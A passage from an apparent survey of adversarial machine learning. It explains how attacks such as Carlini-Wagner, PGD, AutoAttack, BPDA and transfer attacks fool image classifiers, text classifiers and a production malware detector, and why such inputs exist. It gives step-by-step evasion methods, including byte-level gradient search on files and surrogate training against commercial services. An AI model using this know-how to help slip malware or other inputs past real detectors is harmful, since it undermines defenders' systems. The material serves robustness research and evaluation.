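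A tie is of little use to an attacker. Setting κ = 0.5, with a large enough c, puts the dog score 0.5 ahead, giving it a probability of 62%, and raises the perturbation's L2 size to 0.24. Biggio and Roli's objection to minimal perturbations therefore applies more to the usual setting of κ = 0 than to the method.

In a deep network, c is harder to choose, because a large value can make the search change the image more than necessary to reach the new class. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works by repeatedly narrowing the range and solving the problem again each time. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each new pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the attacker can search over all values of w without producing an invalid pixel.

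Szegedy and colleagues' original search also weighed the size of the change against misclassification, but it used the cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible penalties and found that the best produced changes about three times smaller than the worst. Cross-entropy did badly because its gradient is tiny when the model is confident. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A penalty weight c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. The scores before softmax change much more evenly.

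A solution can also fail when the attacker saves it. Image files normally store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding can undo a very small change. When rounding breaks the attack, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel value at a time until it works again. They report no case where this failed.

Their L∞ version penalises every pixel change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold. Their L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing a pixel that contributed little, until the remaining pixels are too few to change the label. They compared the L∞ version with FGSM and iterated FGSM on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each attack could make as large a change as it needed. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with the average L∞ size of the successful changes in brackets.

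| Attack | Any wrong class | Random chosen class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

The three attacks work equally well here if the attacker can use any error, and FGSM is by far the quickest. A single step is nearly useless, though, to an attacker who needs a particular class. With a good method, targeting a class takes only a modest change to the image, about 1% of the brightness range even for the least likely class. None of the attacks needed more than a few minutes per image on 2016 hardware.

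An attacker who doesn't care which error he gets can use an untargeted attack. Yuan and colleagues describe two ways to build one: running a targeted attack towards several classes and keeping the smallest change, or directly reducing the probability of the correct class.

Two older attacks still appear in many comparisons. DeepFool is untargeted and minimises the L2 size of the perturbation. It treats the network as linear, calculates the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, takes that step and repeats until the label changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack is targeted and tries to change few pixels. It uses gradients to find the pair of pixels that most raises the chosen class while lowering the others, changes both and looks for the next pair. The search over pairs makes it impractical for large images. On Inception v3, each step would have required examining about 2³⁶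 (69 billion) combinations.

### Words and bytes

An attacker can't change a word slightly the way he can make a pixel slightly brighter. Text classifiers turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker can compute the gradient for those numbers, but a small step along it usually gives numbers that don't correspond to any word.

He can use the gradient to rank substitutions instead. If the current word has the embedding e and a possible replacement has the embedding e′, then replacing it changes the loss by roughly

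(e′ − e) · ∇L

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For a review of 20 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one word. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for all of them. But a different word is a big jump, and the estimate is only reliable for small ones, so the attacker has to run the best candidates through the model to see what they really do.

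Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and gives "a slow but charming film" a 10% probability of being negative. The attacker wants "negative", so he tries to lower the loss for that class from its starting value of 2.30. The figures below are invented to show how the ranking can mislead.

| Replacement for "charming" | Loss estimated from the gradient | Actual loss | Probability of "negative" |
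|---|---|---|---|
| winsome | 1.2 | 2.1 | 12% |
| quaint | 1.5 | 0.6 | 55% |
| delightful | 2.0 | 2.4 | 9% |

The gradient ranks "winsome" first, but computing the actual losses shows that "quaint" is the word that changes the label. The attacker would have chosen the wrong word if he had relied on the gradient alone, but using it saved him from testing the whole vocabulary.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, use a search of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on the bytes of a file. The victim model identifies file types. Each round goes like this:

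1. Use the gradient to list the most promising replacements at every position the attacker may change.
2. Make a batch of candidates, each with one random replacement from those lists at one random position.
3. Compute the actual loss of every candidate.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

The loss here is for the class the attacker wants. If any error will do, he instead looks for the candidate with the highest loss for the correct class. The random choice in the second step lets him try lower-ranked replacements, which matters because the ranking is so rough.

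The search does not protect the payload. It might replace "charming" with "dreadful", which would make "negative" the right answer. The attacker therefore has to restrict the lists beforehand, for instance to synonyms, or to parts of a file that can change without affecting what it does. Nasr and colleagues give the example of a comment in a web page's code, where any number of bytes can change without altering what the visitor sees. An attacker who can change many such bytes has much more freedom than one who must preserve the meaning of a short sentence.

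### When the gradient attack fails

Failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. For example, suppose the designer of the thousand-input classifier adds a step that rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before applying the weights. A tiny change to an input now almost never changes the rounded value, so the score stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD started from the original picture never moves.

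Rounding hides the slope, but the classifier is about as easy to fool as before. If the attacker again moves each value by 0.05 against its weight, about half the values cross a rounding threshold, assuming they are spread evenly between thresholds. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 0.1, so the score falls by about 1,000 × ½ × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2.5, the same as without rounding.

Large scores can also hide the gradient. If the toy classifier's scores for cat and dog were 1,000 times as large, at 2,900 and 2,500, every label would stay the same. But the probability of "dog" would be about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient would then also be zero. This is roughly what happened with defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found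 that it made the scores about a hundred times larger, and that earlier attacks failed largely because the gradient had vanished. Their own attack, which uses the scores directly, succeeded every time.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access and none of which came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, while keeping to the budgets and assumptions in the defenders' own papers. They distinguish three causes:

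| Problem | Example of a defence | Accuracy under the defenders' strongest attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients: missing or wrong | Turn each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Stochastic gradients: different on every run | Resize and pad the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients: far too small or too large | "Purify" the image through a long chain of calculations | 46% | 9% |

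For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues use a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the model normally to get its output, but when they compute the gradient, they replace the troublesome step with a smooth function that gives similar results. If the step changes the image only slightly, they can often treat it as if it did nothing. In the rounding example, this gives the attacker the signs of the weights. The gradient from BPDA is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations, but it still works.

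Against defences that use randomness, attackers average the gradient over many random draws, so that the perturbation works whatever the draw. One such defence resizes images at random. Its designers had considered an attack on a larger set of random patterns but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The averaged attack reached randomly chosen target classes on every image, even when it counted as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten tries.

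When a long calculation makes the gradient vanish or explode, they suggest searching over a different set of variables for which the gradient behaves better. BPDA can also work here, and they used it on the purifying defence in the table. The defence that they only partially circumvented also purified images, and their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both trained on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues. Turning pixels into ones and zeros had seemed to improve on it, giving 80% accuracy when combined with adversarial training. The new attack reduced the combination's accuracy to 30%, lower than that of the training alone.

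Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Attacks without access to the parameters do better than attacks with it.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring the success rate to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

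Each should be impossible if the attack is working properly. For example, an attacker who has the parameters can always ignore them and use a method that doesn't need them, so having them shouldn't make the attack less successful.

These mistakes continued after 2018. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined SABRE, a defence that filters images before classifying them and whose paper a leading security conference had accepted that year. The paper reported about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. SABRE's designers replied that an attack method wouldn't necessarily find such a perturbation, but an attacker can make an image grey without searching or computing a gradient.

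The cause was in the test code, which wrapped SABRE's filter in BPDA and so replaced the filter's usable gradient with a much worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and with enough steps the accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then released three revised versions. In the last, PGD's steps made the model more accurate, so Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

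### AutoAttack

Many of these failures came from badly chosen settings, such as too large a step or a loss with no gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to take those choices away from the tester. It has since become the standard test for defences against small perturbations of images. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

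- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
- The same version of PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, also for nine classes.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, keeps those that help and never uses a gradient.

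An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that are robust.

The self-adjusting PGD starts with a step of 2ε, big enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size wasn't cut at that check. After each cut, it returns to the best picture so far. The smaller steps shift the search from exploring widely to refining its best result.

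The second attack avoids the problem of large scores by using a loss that stays the same when all the scores grow by the same factor. In its basic form, the loss is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with a minus sign in front. Suppose the toy classifier had a third class, bird, with a score of 0.9. The loss for the cat would be −(2.9 − 2.5)/(2.9 − 0.9) = −0.2. If every score were 1,000 times as large, the loss would still be −0.2, whereas the cross-entropy would have vanished. The version aimed at chosen classes uses a slightly different formula with the same property.

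Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that used no randomness. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts that required far more computation.

The results also show why one attack isn't enough. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. On another, FAB caused no errors, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Since Square Attack doesn't use gradients, this kind of result strongly suggests that the model's gradients are masked.

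These results mostly supported Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD. Their MNIST model's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 89.62% to 88.50%, and their CIFAR-10 model's from 47.04% to 44.04%. The original tests had only slightly overstated the robustness of models trained against PGD. The large drops came mostly from defences that had spoiled the gradient or the loss.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples because its designers fixed its settings without knowing which defence it would face. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. A careful tester also tries an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence after reading how it works. The designers of the SABRE defence included AutoAttack in their tests and took "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several ready-made attacks for each image. Carlini objects that this leaves out the attacker who studies the defence,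 which any attacker with full access can do.

Only a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. For one of the MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, a proof guarantees that no perturbation within ε = 0.3 can bring the accuracy below 93.32%. AutoAttack got it down to 93.96%, so even a perfect attack could lower it by at most another 0.64 percentage points. At the time, training methods that allowed such proofs could not match training on adversarial examples for larger perturbations of colour photographs, and for most models testers could rely only on the results of attacks.

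## Why do these inputs exist, and why do different models share them?

Researchers can reliably compute adversarial examples but don't agree on why they exist. The near-linearity of networks helps explain why many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect on the output, but not why a model responds to those particular changes, or why a separately trained model often responds to them too. The main explanations are gaps in the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and patterns in the data that predict labels but mean nothing to people. In 2022, researchers suggested another explanation, based on how networks store what they learn, which others have tested more fully since 2025.

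### Gaps in the training data

A training set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and some of its labels are usually wrong. A network flexible enough to fit every label may behave oddly between the examples. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a case where this alone makes a network vulnerable. The images are all black or all white except for slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule that checks whether an image is mostly dark or mostly light withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to +1.

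Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust, probably because its decision boundary had not yet changed to fit the wrong labels.

Gaps and wrong labels can therefore be enough to cause adversarial examples. But if they were the only cause, networks trained on different examples should mostly have different weaknesses, and in practice they share many.

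### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then ran PGD but kept each point on its own sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. They found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

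They proved that on this dataset, any classifier with a small error rate must have errors close to most points. Suppose 1% of a sphere's surface is misclassified. On an ordinary globe, the errors could all lie around the north pole, above about latitude 78°, and most points would be far away. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the surface lies near the equator, so a polar cap that contains 1% of it extends down to about latitude 6°. A cap is the shape that keeps errors as far as possible from a typical point. The average distance to the nearest error is then roughly

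Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.10. For one error in 10 million, it gives only 0.23.

The proof allows for a classifier that makes no errors. A simpler network, whose design suited the spheres, learned to separate them perfectly from unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires, and it had adversarial examples. Even a network that started from a perfect solution developed adversarial examples within 1,000 training steps, because training reduced the average loss but made the worst cases worse. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a robust classifier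 for the spheres.

Unlike points on a sphere, real images also vary much more in some directions than in others. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies 6.59 from a typical digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow a classifier about as accurate as this one to be roughly five times as robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, also concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

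### Patterns that people don't notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that models are vulnerable partly because they learn patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

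Suppose every cat picture in a collection had a faint checkerboard pattern, with alternate pixels 0.01 lighter and 0.01 darker, and every dog picture had the reverse. People wouldn't notice the pattern, but it would predict the label perfectly. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model can learn to use the checkerboard as readily as ears or tails. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.02 could turn one pattern into the other.

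To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training picture, they chose a new class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to find a small perturbation that made the classifier choose the new class. For CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5.
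4. They replaced the picture's label with the new class.
5. They trained a new classifier on only these altered pictures and labels.
6. They tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

In the new training set, a picture marked "cat" might show a dog, with no catlike features that a person could see. The table shows how many ordinary test pictures the new classifiers got right. Restricted ImageNet consists of larger photographs of animals, sorted into nine groups.

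| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is more striking because the visible shapes in that training set consistently go with the wrong label. A model that learned only those shapes would also put ordinary test pictures in the next class and get almost none right. The trained model got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

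Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the training picture. A classifier trained with standard methods on these rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures got 85.4% of unmodified test pictures right, and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. A classifier trained the same way on the original pictures got 4.5% right under the same attack. The data therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same.

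### What critics replied

One objection is that the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. A perturbation towards "airplane", for example, might make a picture slightly bluer. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment. The objection is weaker for the next-class experiment, where the picture's original shapes are much stronger than any such traces and point to the wrong answer.

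Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He changed PGD so that each step pushed the victim model towards the chosen wrong class while keeping ten other networks' predictions correct. The resulting examples fooled the victim model 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8%. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

He then repeated the next-class experiment with these examples. The new classifier got 2.5% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 23.7% when he used ordinary PGD, and it put 75.9% of the pictures in the next class. It had learned the visible shapes because the perturbations contained no pattern it could learn instead.

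In a response published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples, which taught a new model nothing, didn't transfer to other models either, as their account predicts. Nakkiran's results seem to limit their claim without refuting it. He also objects that every dataset has non-robust features under their definition. If he is right, the retraining experiment is better evidence for their account than the definition is.

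### Overlapping features inside a network

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for different features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. Suppose 100 features unrelated to dogs each overlap the "dog" direction by 0.05. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the dog reading, but raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the overlaps rarely matter, but an attacker can activate many together.

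*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended a 2022 experiment in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues had shown this effect. Gorton and Lewis used small networks that represent 100 features with only 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. They also studied ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, and estimated how many features were active using a sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to separate overlapping features. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in ResNet18's last stage from an estimated 126 to 351.

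In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used networks simple enough that they could calculate the best perturbation from the overlaps between features. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a model vulnerable.

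*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work to Ilyas and colleagues' account. It argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. On synthetic data built with known robust and non-robust features, the networks dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

### Why models share weaknesses

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three levels of transfer, from easiest to hardest:

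- Between models with the same architecture, trained on different data.
- Between different architectures trained for the same task.
- Between models trained for different tasks, such as naming the main object in a picture and locating every object in it.

Patterns in the data could explain transfer at the first two levels, because models that learn the same task from similar data are likely to find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on next-class pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from these pictures. Models for different tasks probably have fewer patterns in common, which would make transfer harder.

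In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many adversarial directions two models share. A perturbation along the gradient raises the loss fastest, but one at an angle to it may still raise the loss enough. If a step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the amount needed, steps of the same length in up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions can each raise it just enough. More generally, if the step along the gradient raises the loss by s times the amount needed, there are up to about s² such directions, limited by the number of input values. This calculation treats the loss as linear, so they tested each direction on the actual models.

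For two simple networks trained on MNIST, an average of about 44 directions fooled the surrogate model, and about 25 of these also fooled the victim model. Random combinations of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate, and only two of these also fooled the victim.

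Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between models' decision boundaries by moving from a digit towards the nearest digit of another class, an adversarial example, or a random image. For most pairs of models and directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit. Towards an adversarial example, one network's boundary was 1.64 from the digit on average, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 apart. A perturbation slightly larger than the minimum needed to fool the surrogate was therefore usually enough to fool the victim too.

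However, models don't have to share their weaknesses. To show this, Tramèr and colleagues took pictures of the digits 3 and 7 and altered the two centre pixels so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel alone indicates the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit.

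Ordinary perturbations could still fool the linear model, and flipping the signs of the centre pixels could fool the quadratic model, but neither attack worked on the other model. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% of attacks had transferred. It isn't clear whether any real dataset separates models in this way.

### Choosing a surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how well an attack transfers. If the perturbation is small and has L2 length ε,

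rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With full access to the victim, the cosine is 1. If it is 0.3, the attack raises the loss by 30% as much. Even 0.1 is useful to an attacker. On a photograph with 150,528 values, it makes the perturbation about 39 times as effective as typical random noise of the same length.

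The attacker can't change the victim's gradient but can choose the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues tested several types of model on handwritten digits and Android malware. Within each type, simpler surrogates generally worked better, even when trained on only 20% of the surrogate training data. Their loss functions were smoother and changed less when the researchers retrained the models on different data, so the attacks depended less on the quirks of one model. However, fooling a simple surrogate took larger changes to the input.

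*Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 image models, reports that adversarially trained surrogates also produce more transferable attacks than ordinary ones. This fits the finding about smoothness, since adversarial training tends to make the loss smoother. It's harder to reconcile with the idea that transfer comes only from non-robust features, because adversarial training discourages models from using them. One possible explanation is that the study's large budget, 16 of 255 brightness levels, lets attacks alter features that even robust models use.

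### Which explanations conflict?

The explanations conflict mainly in their strongest forms. Models trained on mislabelled adversarial examples can classify ordinary pictures correctly, so overfitting cannot be the only cause. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training has made image models more robust without reducing their ordinary errors. This could not happen if high-dimensional geometry made adversarial examples inevitable at a given error rate.

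Weaker forms of these explanations are compatible. In the spheres experiment, limited data left a few errors, and the geometry put those errors close to almost every point. Non-robust features could also explain why robust models need more training data. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a model that can't rely on these features gets less information from each example.

The role of superposition is less settled. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it might be the main cause, and interpret the relabelling experiment as evidence that perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features. But the checkerboard classifier would be vulnerable even if it had only one feature and therefore no superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed, which would be needed to measure how much superposition contributes.

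## How well does an attack built on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't see the victim model's parameters can compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. In published tests the success rate ranges from 0% to nearly 100%. It depends mostly on whether the attacker needs a particular error and on how much the surrogate has in common with the victim model. A transfer attack goes like this:

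1. Download a surrogate that does a similar job to the victim model, or train one.
2. Compute an adversarial example on the surrogate, usually with a version of PGD.
3. Save it as an ordinary file.
4. Submit the file to the victim model once.

The attacker learns nothing from the victim model about his adversarial example until the last step, so he can't correct a perturbation that narrowly fails. The advantage is that the victim model's owner sees one odd input instead of a long series of trials. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies skip the third step and test unrounded pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store.

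### Training a surrogate on the victim's answers

In early transfer experiments, the attacker needed a large set of labelled examples to train a surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that he could do without one if the victim model would label inputs for him. They attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained for their own account. They could see only the label it gave to each picture. Their method was:

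1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind. In one test, they drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad.
2. Have the victim model label them.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled pictures.
4. Make one new picture from each existing picture x and add it to the set.
5. Return to step 2.

The formula for the new pictures is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

where F_c is the surrogate's output for class c, the label that the victim model gave to x, and λ is the step size, here 0.1. The step resembles FGSM, but its purpose is to find pictures for which the output is changing, since those reveal most about where the victim model draws its boundaries. Pictures made by adding random noise didn't work, and surrogates trained on them failed to learn the task.

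Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 pictures into 6,400. The resulting surrogate got only 67% of ordinary test digits right, compared with about 95% for the victim model. Even so, 78.72% of the adversarial examples the researchers built on it using FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled the victim model. When they started from 150 standard test digits instead of their own drawings, the figure was 84.24%. An attacker can evidently find changes that fool the victim model by using a surrogate that is much less accurate.

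The same method produced error rates of 96.19% and 88.94% on models that Amazon and Google had trained for the researchers, even though the surrogates were simple linear classifiers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also reported attacks on models hosted by those two companies, as part of a wider study of transfer between different types of model.

The attacker had little control over which error the model made. As the allowed perturbation grew, the MetaMind model classified most digits as 4s or 8s. At ε = 0.25, it classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, which would be useful to a forger only if he wanted an 8.

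The surrogate's architecture seems to matter somewhat, although Papernot and colleagues concluded that it has little effect. In their test with ε = 0.4, adversarial examples built on a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim model fooled the victim 75.74% of the time, while those built on eight other surrogates did so between 43.48% and 65.95% of the time.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

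*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes and a harder test than small pictures of digits. It used five networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples optimised on one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 brightness levels out of 255, which exceeds today's usual limit of 16 per pixel. Changes of less than 2 levels were enough to fool the original network but transferred poorly.

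Targeted examples, by contrast, "almost never transfer with their target labels". A targeted attack on a picture of a cat has to make both models give the same wrong label, such as "airliner", whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any label other than "cat".

Liu and colleagues improved the odds by attacking several surrogates together. As Yuan and colleagues present it, the attacker looks for the picture x′ that minimises

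−log(Σ αᵢ pᵢ(t, x′)) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖

Here pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the chosen class t, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and λ sets the weight on the size of the perturbation. Suppose there are four equally weighted surrogates, and the perturbation makes three of them give t a probability of 1 and the fourth a probability of 0. The average probability is then 0.75 and the first term is 0.29. That term approaches zero only if all four probabilities approach 1. A perturbation that works on four separately trained models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them, so it is more likely to work on a fifth.

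With this method, a large proportion of targeted examples produced the attacker's chosen labels on a network that the attack had not used. Both targeted and untargeted examples also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service. Liu and colleagues knew neither its model nor its training data, and its labels were very different from ImageNet's.

They also found that different networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular, although their decision boundaries lined up well. Based on Demontis and colleagues' formula, the nearly perpendicular gradients would help explain why the small perturbations transferred so badly.

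### Why the plain attack transfers badly

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the fullest comparison of methods. It uses 1,000 images, a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255 and, for most attacks, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The victim models include VGG-16, a convolutional network like ResNet-50, and ViT, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

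The plain iterative attack fooled ResNet-50, the model it was built on, on 99.6% of images, but it fooled VGG-16 on only 36.5% and ViT on 7.5%. A single FGSM step was only half as successful on ResNet-50 but transferred better, fooling VGG-16 on 54.6% of images and ViT on 11.9%. The extra steps had overfitted the perturbation to details peculiar to ResNet-50, just as a model overfits when it memorises its training examples.

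The simplest remedy is momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The total g starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Dividing by this sum stops a step with unusually steep slopes from dominating the total. The second line is the earlier PGD step, but it uses the sign of the total instead of the sign of the latest gradient.

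Suppose μ = 1 and one pixel's slopes over three steps, after the division, are +3, −1 and +2 in some small unit. The plain attack moves the pixel up, down and up. With momentum, the attack follows the running totals, which are 3, 2 and 4, so it moves the pixel up every time. A slope that reverses for one step probably reflects a local irregularity in the surrogate's loss that other models are unlikely to share. Momentum raised success to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT.

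Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families. The table shows what each family is meant to correct and how well its best method performed. The best method is the one with the highest average over all the models in the benchmark, which include ResNet-50 and several defended models.

| Family | What it tries to correct | Best method | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
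| Gradient-based | Erratic steps and narrow peaks in the loss | MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| Input transformation | Dependence on the exact position and scale of the picture | OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Advanced objective | Dependence on the surrogate's final output | BFA | 94.1% | 52.7% |
| Model-related | Peculiarities of the surrogate's structure or training | DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% |
| Ensemble | Dependence on a single surrogate | MBA | used as a surrogate | 53.7% |
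| Generation-based | Separate search for every image | LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% |

MEF, the best gradient-based method, samples points around the current picture and searches for a region where the loss is high throughout. Such a region is more likely than a narrow peak to overlap with a region of high loss on the victim model, whose peak may lie slightly to one side of the surrogate's.

Input transformations serve a similar purpose. At each step, the attacker makes altered copies of the picture, for example by resizing it, shifting it, or cutting it into blocks and shuffling them, and averages the gradients computed on the copies. Averaging keeps only the perturbations that work on most of the copies. OPS, which combines many such operations with random noise, fooled every undefended model in the benchmark on at least 90% of images.

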